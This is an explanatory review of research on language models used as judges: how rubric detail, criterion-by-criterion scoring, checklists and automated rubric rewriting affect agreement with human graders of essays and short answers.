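Naming the criterion improved GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people, and the rest of the rubric added almost nothing. The full rubric improved agreement for the smallest Llama model, but it lowered Phi-3's agreement compared with the name alone.

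The correlation changed much more on some individual criteria than these averages show. Averaged over the judges, it rose from 0.749 to 0.928 for harmlessness with the full rubric but fell from 0.444 to 0.339 for insightfulness. The rubric helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is, such as whether a story contains a surprise. Murugadoss and colleagues argue that models can already recognize fluent or relevant text well and need more guidance on unusual criteria.

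Later studies have found cases where the rubric matters more. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed the criteria from prompts but kept the reference answer. Correlation with human ratings fell from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama 3.1 70B. Their dataset has detailed criteria written by hand for its tasks, which would be harder to infer than the meaning of "fluency". Even so, describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five.

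Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, reached a similar conclusion with 12,100 essays by learners of English. Three of the four models agreed with experts almost as well with a 78-word rubric as with the original 375-word one, and both rubrics worked better than none. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed less with experts as the rubric became more detailed, because its scores kept rising. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), which covers 1,200 student answers, found that a structured rubric raised agreement with human graders for every model tested.

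*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most recent comparison and used ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Detailed prompts hardly changed the models' agreement with people on whether a sentence was positive or negative (Krippendorff's alpha stayed at about 0.96). On how toxic a sentence was, alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Most of that gain came from one scale, which ran from −3 to 3 and led judges to overrate toxicity unless the prompt explained the scale.

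Detail in the prompt had a different effect when the judges checked answers to 600 difficult questions against an answer key. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of errors that were wrong answers accepted by the judge fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one. Judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or about 21 errors each, so wrongly accepted answers fell from roughly 17 to 11, and wrongly rejected ones rose by about the same number. Such a change brings a judge closer to strict human graders and further from lenient ones, even if it is no more accurate than before. The accuracy figures depend partly on agreement among judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of their judge set-ups gave it, and settled only the remaining cases by hand.

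### Short examples and long elaborations

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of adding detail to the same criteria. Their benchmark has 2,593 criteria, all written by human experts, for long reports by AI research tools. In one test, they added a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy. In the other, a language model rewrote each criterion with extra qualifications and examples. The table shows macro F1 between the judge and the experts when the judge decides only whether a report meets a criterion.

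| Reports by | Criterion without examples | With short examples | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples raised agreement with the experts slightly, but the rewriting lowered it sharply. With the rewritten criteria, the judge scored not far above chance, which would be about 0.5 if the two verdicts were equally common. Allowing a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered the scores, but the pattern was the same. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge may have applied the new criteria well while the experts' labels still reflected the old ones.

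Having a model rewrite the rubric can also help when a program checks each new version against human scores. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) reports that this method improved scoring for four of five models on ASAP, but for only two of the five on the learner essays that Yoshida used.

Even good examples can raise a judge's agreement on one criterion and lower it on another. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small models as judges of whether chatbot replies comply with European rules on AI and data protection. The test set had 49 cases across five criteria, with four yes-or-no questions for each case. Adding five worked examples per criterion raised overall agreement with the reference answers by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three of the judges. For the fourth, Qwen3 1.7B, overall agreement fell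 by 0.2 points. Its agreement on prompt injection, where a user tries to override a chatbot's instructions, rose by 43.7 points, but its agreement on human oversight fell by 30 points.

Those two figures are very uncertain because each criterion had only about ten cases. Dussert estimates that the likely margin of error on an agreement rate is close to 30 points either way. Trivial changes can also shift a small judge's results this much. Another of the four, Phi-4-mini, lost 25 points on data privacy when only the order of the questions changed. Still, the total would not have shown that anything had changed.

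### Do judges respond to what the rubric means?

All these edits rely on the judge reading the rubric and applying it to the work. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found reasons to doubt this for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion, without the reply. On criteria for medical chatbot replies, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

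This could have an innocent explanation, since some requirements are harder to meet than others and a classifier could learn which. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the reply the same. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. Their expectation that it would change every time is too strict, because a reply that never mentions a dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". In most of the unchanged cases, the judge failed the reply both times.

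In another test, whose results are harder to explain away, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and showed the judge two replies, one written to meet it and one written to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Some of the replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them. The researchers describe the link between wording and verdicts as an association and say they have not shown that the wording causes the verdicts.

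A larger test suggests that a rubric's form affects scores from more than just one small judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on the score levels but kept the descriptions, so the best work might get a 1 instead of a 5. The researchers converted the scores back and compared them with the judge's original scores. They also ran the original rubric a second time to measure random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never higher with the reversed numbers than in the repeat run. The size of the loss varied, but every judge was affected to some degree. People who read only the descriptions would have no reason to change their scores after this edit, so any change in the judge's scores beyond random variation comes from the numbers.

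## Why can scores given criterion by criterion depart from an overall judgement?

Someone has to choose a rule for combining several criterion scores into one mark. A teacher who gives an overall mark doesn't have to follow any such rule. The two kinds of mark can therefore rank essays differently even if every criterion score is right.

### Two essays and three rules

Suppose experts score two essays on four criteria, using the exam board's scale from 1 to 6.

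| | Argument | Organisation | Word choice | Conventions | Sum | Marks of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 2 of 4 |
| Essay B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 3 of 4 |

Essay A reads smoothly and has hardly any errors, but its argument is weak. Essay B argues well but has many spelling mistakes. If the team adds up the marks with equal weights, A is ahead. If it instead asks a yes-or-no question about each criterion, with "yes" for a mark of 4 or more, B is ahead by three yeses to two. Each essay beats the other on two criteria, so neither ranks higher under Pareto dominance, which requires the better essay to be no worse on any criterion.

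With a sum, a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. The share of "yes" answers does not reflect how far a mark is above or below the line, so a 6 counts the same as a 4. Pareto dominance allows no trade-offs, which leaves many pairs unranked. If the four criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, one essay would dominate the other in one pair in eight, and a fifth criterion would cut that to one in sixteen. Scores on different criteria usually rise and fall together, so the real share is higher. Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance for their essays and treat the resulting agreement as a lower bound. For instruction following, they used the share of "yes" answers.

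A teacher reads both essays and gives B the higher overall mark. The other essay has the higher total when the criterion scores are added up, although nobody has mis-scored anything.

### What the teacher may be doing differently

The teacher may give argument more weight than it has in the sum. If argument counts w times as much as each other criterion, A's total is 3w + 15 and B's is 5w + 10, so B has the higher total when w is more than 2.5.

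Weights matter most for pairs of essays with opposite strengths, like this one. Over a whole set of essays they often matter little, because good essays tend to be good in most respects. If every pair of criteria correlates at 0.5 and the scores are equally spread out, a sum that counts argument three times correlates at about 0.97 with an equal-weight sum. If the criteria are unrelated, that correlation is 0.87. An experiment in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. With one judge, a simple scheme in which a model rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5 was the most accurate. With another, a more elaborate weighting raised accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points.

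A criterion's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If every essay gets a 5 for conventions, conventions can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compared essays by language models with essays by Korean students and found a gap of 18.35 points in the total score. Two criteria about formal features, on which scores were close to the maximum, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The total was a poor guide to the qualities that were hardest to judge. Human readers agreed well on the total, with an intraclass correlation of 0.821 (1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on creativity (0.405) and natural phrasing (0.231).

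The teacher may also reward something that isn't on the list, such as originality. Two essays with identical marks on all four criteria could then get different overall marks, and no weighting of the four could reproduce that difference.

Criteria can also interact. Suppose the teacher never gives an essay a higher overall mark than its argument deserves. A's average is 4.5, but its weak argument limits its mark to 3, while B's mark is still its average, 3.75. Better word choice can then raise the mark of an essay with a strong argument, but it can't raise A's. In a weighted sum, the same improvement in word choice adds the same amount to both marks, so no set of weights can reproduce the teacher's rule.

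Scores from all-or-nothing items depart from an overall judgement when people give partial credit. An essay with one excellent piece of evidence and one feeble one may fail the item "supports the claim with two pieces of evidence", whereas a teacher would give most of the credit. An essay that narrowly missed all ten items on a checklist would score zero, but a person might give it a respectable mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites research in which physics graders often judged the reasoning they could see rather than matching it strictly to a rubric. It also cites an exam taken by 252 students on which fine-grained rubrics sometimes made automated grading less accurate.

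Finally, an early impression can influence later scores, which is called the halo effect. A reader who admires B's argument may be generous about its spelling. Becker (2010) notes that analytic scoring by people may improve reliability but has the drawback that the score for one trait can influence the score for another. Language models also show the effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. When a model gave all five scores in one request, the scores reflected a common impression. Using separate requests halved the effect in a follow-up test. There was no credible evidence that the effect was larger in the models than in trained human raters.

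Unlike the other mechanisms, halo usually brings criterion scores closer to the overall judgement. When human scores contain halo, a judge may even agree with them better by ignoring the criteria. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found that models asked for one overall score sometimes matched people's scores for a particular trait better than models asked about that trait. Halo in the human scores could explain this, but so could a real correlation between the traits.

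### How a better criterion can make a worse total

Suppose the team's judge starts with a vague description of conventions, and B's strong argument leads it to give B a 6 for conventions instead of a 2. All its other scores are correct. The judge's totals are then 19 for B and 18 for A, so it ranks B above A, as the teacher does. The team then adds a guide to how many errors each level allows. The judge now correctly gives B a 2 for conventions, B's total drops to 15, and the judge no longer agrees with the teacher.

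The same can happen over a whole set of essays. In a simple example, there are two criteria, argument and conventions, whose true scores are unrelated and equally spread out. The teacher's overall marks depend only on argument. The judge scores argument perfectly, but because of halo its conventions score is the average of the essay's true scores for conventions and argument.

| | Judge's conventions score with true conventions | Judge's total with the teacher's overall mark |
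|---|---|---|
| Before the edit, with halo | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| After the edit, without halo | 1.00 | 0.71 |

These correlations follow from the set-up, not from an experiment. A teacher who ignores conventions completely is an extreme case, but the holistic raters for ASAP task 1 were told to do much the same. The underlying problem is that the total gives conventions equal weight, and the judge's original error had hidden this. Dropping conventions from the total would make the match perfect.

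### A taxonomy of faulty rubrics

Several of these problems appear in RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric failures that Aich and colleagues built from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. A language model proposed initial categories based on the experts' critiques, and the experts revised them over four rounds.

| Failure | What is wrong with the rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no examples or rules to pin them down |
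| Ungrounded verification | Graders must check facts without an answer key, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic criteria | One item bundles several requirements, with no rule for partial credit |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task asked for |
| Rigid criteria | An item demands more, or something narrower, than the task did |
| Redundant criteria | Two or more items score the same thing |
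| Hackability | Padding, such as extra citations, can earn top marks |
| Misaligned criteria | An item scores the wrong objective or rests on a false assumption |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items can make up for failing the main requirement |

The first three flaws make scores hard to reproduce, but the rest can occur even when raters apply a rubric with perfect consistency. Aich and colleagues illustrate bad weighting with a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for review. The rubric gives 5 points each for the file name, a reported error figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation, so a memo that gives the wrong advice can still earn 15 of the 16 points. Redundant items have a similar effect, since a rubric that lists "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" separately triples the weight of clarity.

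Bad weighting is easy to miss when reading a rubric. Aich and colleagues planted failures in expert-written rubrics and tracked 17 measurements of the rubrics' content. In 75% of cases, a simple classifier using these measurements identified which of eight failures had been planted, compared with 56.7% for a leading language model that read the rubrics. But when they changed only the weights, 16 of the 17 measurements showed no effect.

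In the original expert rubrics, a response that met every criterion except the least heavily weighted essential one still kept 95% of the full score on average. This figure is approximate because the "essential" label came from the panel of model personas described earlier. The study did not measure penalties or rules that make some points conditional on others, which a rubric could use to represent interactions between criteria.

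### Does splitting up the rubric make grading worse?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the RAND Corporation, tested five ways of having a language model grade with a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the model reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the model answers yes or no for each required element in a separate request, and a program adds up the answers.
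- **Criteria decomposition:** a second model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a search program sets their weights using 85 artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy repeatedly rewrites the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers used five models and four benchmarks with human grades. PERSUADE has 235 school essays, BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and HarmBench has 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. They tested decomposition on PERSUADE and HarmBench, and the list of items on BioTAQ and TwistDNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's mean absolute error, adjusted for the length of each benchmark's scale.

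| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split into parts | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.136 (decomposition) | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 (decomposition) | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.144 (list of items) | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.086 (list of items) | 0.133 | 0.188 |

Decomposition gave larger errors than the single rubric for all five models on both benchmarks, although GPT-4.1's results on the essays were almost tied. The list of items also did worse than the single rubric for every model on TwistDNA, but on BioTAQ it reduced the error for the three smaller models. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.175 to 0.148, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues say these gains may be due to chance, but suggest that small models may struggle to apply many requirements at once. Prompt optimisation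 did worse than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, perhaps because it fitted the artificial examples too closely.

This is good evidence against expecting better scores from having a model split up a holistic rubric, but weaker evidence against analytic scoring in general. The essay labels were holistic scores, so a judge using the same holistic rubric had an advantage. A language model wrote the smaller criteria, and the weights came from artificial examples rather than from people's marks. Uniform strictness also raises a judge's mean absolute error. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none were reasoning models.

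The large loss on HarmBench may have a separate cause. Three people each judged whether a response carried out the harmful request, and the researchers added up their verdicts, with a refusal getting zero. A judge that adds up points for several features could give partial credit to a response that people treat as all or nothing, the reverse of the problem with strict checklists.

The best amount of detail may also depend on what the judge scores. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), detailed guidelines helped models that gave one overall score, while short keyword prompts usually worked better for separate traits. But the paper tested the two kinds of scoring on different essay collections, so the essays could explain part of the difference.

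### Right about the whole and strict about the parts

A judge can agree with experts about which piece of work is better while disagreeing with them about most of the details. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals in machine learning, three experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's. They gave each plan an overall score and marked which items it satisfied in a ten-item rubric, which a language model had drawn from published papers. The researchers then compared the experts' majority view with the views of three automated judges.

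| Judge | Same overall preference as experts | Kappa for preference | Same verdict on items, trained / original model | Agreed when experts passed an item, trained / original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 39.7% / 38.9% | 29.3% / 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 52.6% / 58.5% | 45.5% / 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 | 44.0% / 46.0% | 34.1% / 31.2% |

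Of the judges, GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts best on overall preference but worst on single items. In nearly all the item disagreements, the judge failed an item that the experts had passed. The judges agreed with 89–98% of the experts' fails but only 22–49% of their passes. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The study's automated grading was much stricter. It passed an item only if the judge found no breach of any of seven general guidelines, such as a vague solution or an overlooked flaw.

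If a judge is equally strict with both plans, its strictness needn't affect which one it prefers. The agreement figures imply that GPT-5-Thinking passed about 25% of items in the trained model's plans and 18% in the original model's. The experts' majority vote passed about 84% and 78%, so both favoured the trained model. Strictness would matter if plans had to reach a fixed pass mark, because GPT-5-Thinking would fail most of the plans that satisfied the experts.

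A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would have agreed with the experts about 70% of the time, because they preferred that plan in 70% of their comparisons. The 75.3% agreement is only about five points higher, and the margin of error is about nine points either way.

### Can a more reliable test be less valid?

Specialists in educational testing began arguing about a related problem in the 1940s. *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* points out that making a test more reliable makes it more valid only up to a point, after which higher reliability can mean lower validity. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. It seems paradoxical because a valid test must be reliable, and in the simplest theory reliability equals the square of validity, where validity means the correlation between test scores and true ability.

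Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the problem to Gulliksen in 1945 and gives a 1946 illustration by Tucker, in which all the questions on a test are equally difficult. If each question becomes perfectly reliable, everyone either passes them all or fails them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test would give the same result every time, but it couldn't distinguish an excellent student from one who only just passed.

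The table shows this for a test of 20 questions, using a normal-curve model like Tucker's. A student passes a question if their performance on it is above average, so half the students pass each one. Reliability is the correlation between scores on two such tests.

| Correlation between ability and performance on each question | Reliability of the test | Validity of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
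| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Reliability and validity both rise at first, but then validity falls while reliability keeps rising, because the questions increasingly repeat one another. A rubric of 20 yes-or-no items could have the same problem. Sharper wording may help raters agree on each item, but if the same essays pass every item, the total only separates good essays from bad ones. Including both easy and demanding items would help.

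Not everyone thought the paradox mattered in practice. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* reports that Tucker himself thought it safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low, and that Davis saw no conflict between reliable items and efficient measurement. Lord's *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) argued that an ordinary correlation was the wrong statistic, because the relationship between scores and ability is curved. With a statistic that allows for the curve, the range in which the paradox occurs shrinks but doesn't disappear. Lord also thought people could easily exaggerate how often the paradox arises in real tests. The case with perfect reliability is remote from essay marking, where raters seldom agree that well.

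Davida Charney's *The Validity of Using Holistic Scoring to Evaluate Writing* (1984) questioned the practice of training readers until their overall marks agree. Readers who work quickly and have learned to match one another may be relying on easily noticed features, such as handwriting and spelling. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of the writing's quality. Gardiner's *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (2004) describes a similar complaint, that hasty readers let their first impression decide the mark. On this view, careful criterion scores may depart from an overall mark because the overall mark is the poorer measure.

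### The case for checklists

Checklists can also make people's scores more consistent, particularly for mid-level work. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors and GPT-4o score handwritten answers to an exam problem. In the first round, raters scored each of six skills from 0 to 3 based on the whole answer. In the second, they used a checklist to award points for specific steps in each part of the problem. The intraclass correlation among the instructors rose from 0.88 to 0.94 overall, and from 0.28 to 0.89 for mid-level answers.

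The size of the improvement is very uncertain. Each round had only ten answers, and only three of those in the first round were mid-level. The two rounds used different answers, so the second set may have been easier to score, and the instructors had more practice by then. The study compared raters using the same rubric, so it doesn't show whether the checklist totals matched an independent overall judgement.

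The checklist may have helped the instructors agree with one another more than it helped GPT-4o agree with them. The intraclass correlation in this study measures the reliability of the raters' average score, so it should rise when a fifth rater agrees with the other four as well as they agree with one another. In the first round, adding GPT-4o raised it from 0.88 to 0.89, close to the 0.90 expected from such a rater. In the second, such a rater would have raised it from 0.94 to about 0.95, but adding GPT-4o lowered it to between 0.90 and 0.92.

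Larger physics studies also favour detailed rubrics. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), which covers university exams and selection for a Physics Olympiad team, reports that detailed rubrics were central to the strong agreement between AI and official grades. Physics problems have steps that a rubric can list in advance, which is harder to do for a persuasive essay.

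Even in physics, more guidance didn't always help. With a checklist prompt, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation for mid-level answers was between 0.77 and 0.90. When Tang and colleagues added one example of an answer that had earned full marks, the correlation fell to between −0.09 and 0.14.

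## What happens when a program rewrites the rubric to raise a judge's score?

A program can edit a rubric too, by trying many versions and keeping the one that brings the judge's scores closest to a set of human scores. This often improves the judge's agreement with people on new answers, sometimes by a wide margin. But it can replace one kind of error with another, and the agreement score used to choose the rubric usually overstates how good the rubric is.

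### The loop

Suppose the exam board's team hands the editing to a program. Most such programs repeat five steps:

1. The judge scores a batch of essays with the current rubric and gives a short reason for each score.
2. The program compares these scores with the teachers' and counts the errors of each kind, such as essays that got a 4 from the teachers and a 3 from the judge.
3. A second language model, often a stronger one, reads the wrongly scored essays and the judge's reasons, and suggests which parts of the rubric led to the errors.
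4. That model rewrites the rubric.
5. The judge scores a separate set of essays, the validation set, with the new version. The program keeps the new version only if it beats the best one so far.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when several rewrites in a row fail. It changes only the rubric, not the judge. Because the loop uses the validation essays to choose the rubric, they are part of the tuning set, and a fair test still needs held-out essays.

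### Ten short-answer questions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, ran this loop on ten short-answer questions from ASAP-SAS, a companion to the ASAP essay collection. ASAP-SAS has 17,043 student responses with human scores from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. The judge was Qwen3.5-9B, a small, cheap model, and the much stronger GPT-5.4 Thinking diagnosed its errors. For each question, they used 65% of the responses to find errors to learn from, in batches of about 100, used another 15% as the validation set, and held out the remaining 20%.

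The program in this experiment edited the rubric indirectly, by editing general instructions for writing rubrics, which Wang and colleagues call an assessment skill. Qwen then followed these instructions to write a rubric for the question. The instructions could not mention the question's topic, so that people could reuse them elsewhere. They always began with one of three fixed parts written by people: a single sentence, a short paragraph about identifying key pieces of evidence, or a five-step procedure that based the score mainly on how many key elements a response contained. The program never saw an expert rubric.

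The 30 runs covered ten questions, with three starting points for each. Agreement with the human scores on held-out responses rose in 27 runs, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The median gain was 31% of the starting value. The table shows QWK before and after each run.

| Question | No rubric | Expert rubric | One-sentence start | One-paragraph start | Five-step start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
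| 1 | 0.698 | 0.781 | 0.761 → 0.793 | 0.677 → 0.779 | 0.742 → 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.642 | 0.574 → 0.708 | 0.477 → 0.733 | 0.519 → 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.392 → 0.469 | 0.260 → 0.473 | 0.338 → 0.448 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.348 → 0.598 | 0.525 → 0.480 | 0.420 → 0.404 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.421 → 0.670 | 0.400 → 0.643 | 0.512 → 0.663 |
| 6 | 0.676 | 0.708 | 0.703 → 0.769 | 0.705 → 0.756 | 0.646 → 0.728 |
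| 7 | 0.143 | 0.296 | 0.417 → 0.469 | 0.330 → 0.407 | 0.368 → 0.427 |
| 8 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.377 → 0.573 | 0.339 → 0.548 | 0.359 → 0.552 |
| 9 | 0.591 | 0.563 | 0.292 → 0.567 | 0.146 → 0.656 | 0.111 → 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.427 | 0.620 | 0.260 → 0.578 | 0.293 → 0.483 | 0.315 → 0.648 |

The 31% figure is partly due to poor first rubrics. In 19 of the 30 runs, the judge agreed with people less with the first rubric than with no rubric. The final rubric did better than no rubric in 24 of the 30 runs, and the median gain over no rubric was about 14%.

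The final versions also beat the expert rubric in 21 of the 30 runs, with a median gain of 7.7%. The expert rubrics were a weak benchmark for this judge, since on questions 3, 4, 5 and 9 it did slightly worse with them than without. Experts wrote them for human raters, using phrases such as "thoughtful and thorough", which a person can interpret from experience. The program's rubrics had explicit elements and firm boundaries between scores. Wang and colleagues think these rubrics suit language models better, but don't think they are better in general. They didn't test the rubrics with human raters, and one tuned for Qwen might well make teachers less consistent.

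Wang and colleagues repeated the runs for questions 1, 7 and 9 with the responses divided differently, to see how much the results depended on luck. The average result improved every time, and the choice of starting point mattered much less afterwards. On question 9, the gap between the best and worst starting points shrank from 0.235 to 0.028. Single runs were less reliable. In three repeats on question 1 with identical data and the five-step start, two raised QWK from 0.742 to 0.775 and one lowered it to 0.728.

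### Smaller gains elsewhere

The same kind of loop helps less when the judge already does well. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* compared different starting rubrics on two essay collections. On the ASAP essays, rewriting raised QWK from 0.26 to 0.46 when it began with the official rubric, and from 0.17 to 0.48 when it began with one sentence asking for a rating from 1 to 6. On the learner essays, rewriting raised QWK from 0.57 to 0.64 with the one-sentence rubric, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.56 with the official rubric and from 0.59 to 0.58 with a shortened version of the official rubric. The learner essays have only three score levels, so there may have been fewer errors to learn from, though the paper doesn't settle this.

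*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) set a more demanding standard by testing whether a model could replace one of three human annotators without lowering the group's agreement by more than a small margin. One of its methods was GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts by analyzing failures, which it used only with openly available models. Those models passed 18.8% of the tests with GEPA's prompts and 19.8% with an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, so GEPA did not improve the pass rate.

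The prompt optimiser that Dev and colleagues tried did worse than a single rubric in nearly every case, but it learned from artificial examples. The rewriting loops that worked best used real answers with human scores and started with a judge that had plenty of room to improve.

### How "critical stance" became a checklist

Both drops in Wang and colleagues' experiment came on question 4, which asks scorers to judge from the whole response how far a student takes a "critical stance". Agreement fell for the one-paragraph and five-step starts, which both told the model to look for key elements. For the one-paragraph start, Wang and colleagues also counted the errors between scores of 0 and 1.

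| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People gave 0, judge gave 1 | 51 | 9 |
| People gave 1, judge gave 0 | 11 | 82 |
| QWK with people | 0.525 | 0.480 |

The judge was too generous at first, so the program tightened the definitions of the elements. The judge then became too strict, apparently rejecting responses that people had credited for partial understanding. The total number of errors of both kinds rose from 62 to 91. Each correction made the count of elements more exact, but counting elements can miss what a holistic judgement takes in.

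The one-sentence starting rubric, which didn't mention elements, did much better. Its agreement rose from 0.348 to 0.598, the highest of any rubric on this question. That supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, although the result comes from three runs on one question.

The validation step should have prevented the drop, since the program keeps a new version only if it raises QWK on the validation responses, of which there were probably between 200 and 270 for this question. The final version must have raised QWK on those responses but lowered it on the held-out ones, so the true change in QWK may be small. But the change from generous to strict scoring is far too large to be due to chance, and selecting versions by a single overall score does nothing to prevent it. If a second judge had been as generous as Qwen was at the start, agreement between the two would probably have fallen by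 much more than 0.045.

### Repairing one kind of error at a time

One possible remedy is for the program to look at each kind of error separately. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, argue that a model which sees overly strict and overly generous scores mixed together tends to write vague rules that fix neither. They call this rule dilution. Their program, CARO, first builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each combination of human score and judge score occurs. It then picks up to four of the most common errors at a time and has a model write a rule for each.

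For each rule, the program shows the model answers that the judge got wrong in one particular way, along with similar answers the judge got right with low confidence. It also includes the other errors it is trying to fix, so that the model can avoid making them worse. The program tests the rules separately and merged. In 93% of cases, the rubric that did best in validation came from a rule for a single kind of error.

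One test question asks young children how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, the light reflects off it, the reflected light enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. An answer with one or two steps should get a 2, and an answer with no accurate step can get at most a 1.

With the original rubric, the judge gave 24 answers a 1 when they deserved a 2. The program added a rule that any correct step earns a 2, which cut these errors to four. But the judge then gave nine answers a 2 when they deserved a 1, because it had begun to reward answers with no valid step. A later rule required an identifiable step in the light's journey, and vague remarks about "seeing" no longer counted. The undeserved 2s fell from nine to five, and the undeserved 1s stayed at four. Kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55 over the whole run.

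The scoring swung between generous and strict, as it did on question 4, but here the program corrected it. The falcon question also suits such rules because its official scale already depends on counting steps.

Chu and colleagues compared CARO with an unedited expert rubric and with GradeOpt, their earlier program, which handles all the errors together. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored the answers and rewrote the rubrics. The table shows average kappa with human scores on held-out answers.

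| Answers | Expert rubric | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics, 11 yes-or-no criteria | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics teachers, 8 tasks | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Elementary science, 5 tasks | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Both programs improved on the expert rubric by much more than they differed from each other. CARO had the higher kappa on 23 of the 24 tasks and criteria, and it needed about 8,000 model requests per task, while GradeOpt needed about 40,000. The figures for single tasks are less certain than the averages because each task had only about 200 to 430 answers, and the program chose its final rubric using a tenth of them.

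The one exception was the ninth physics criterion, where the judge's accuracy rose from 0.27 with GradeOpt to 0.90 with CARO, but its kappa fell from 0.01 to −0.02. Chu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to an extreme imbalance between the two labels, which lets a judge reach high accuracy without recognising the rare cases.

### Does the tuning carry over to other questions?

Wang and colleagues also used the instructions tuned on each question to write rubrics for the other nine. Depending on the starting point, between 62% and 76% of these transfers gave better agreement than the untuned instructions. The median gain was between 11% and 18%, roughly half the gain from tuning on the question itself. Some of the tuned guidance evidently applied to other questions, such as how to treat vague wording or when to merge two overlapping elements.

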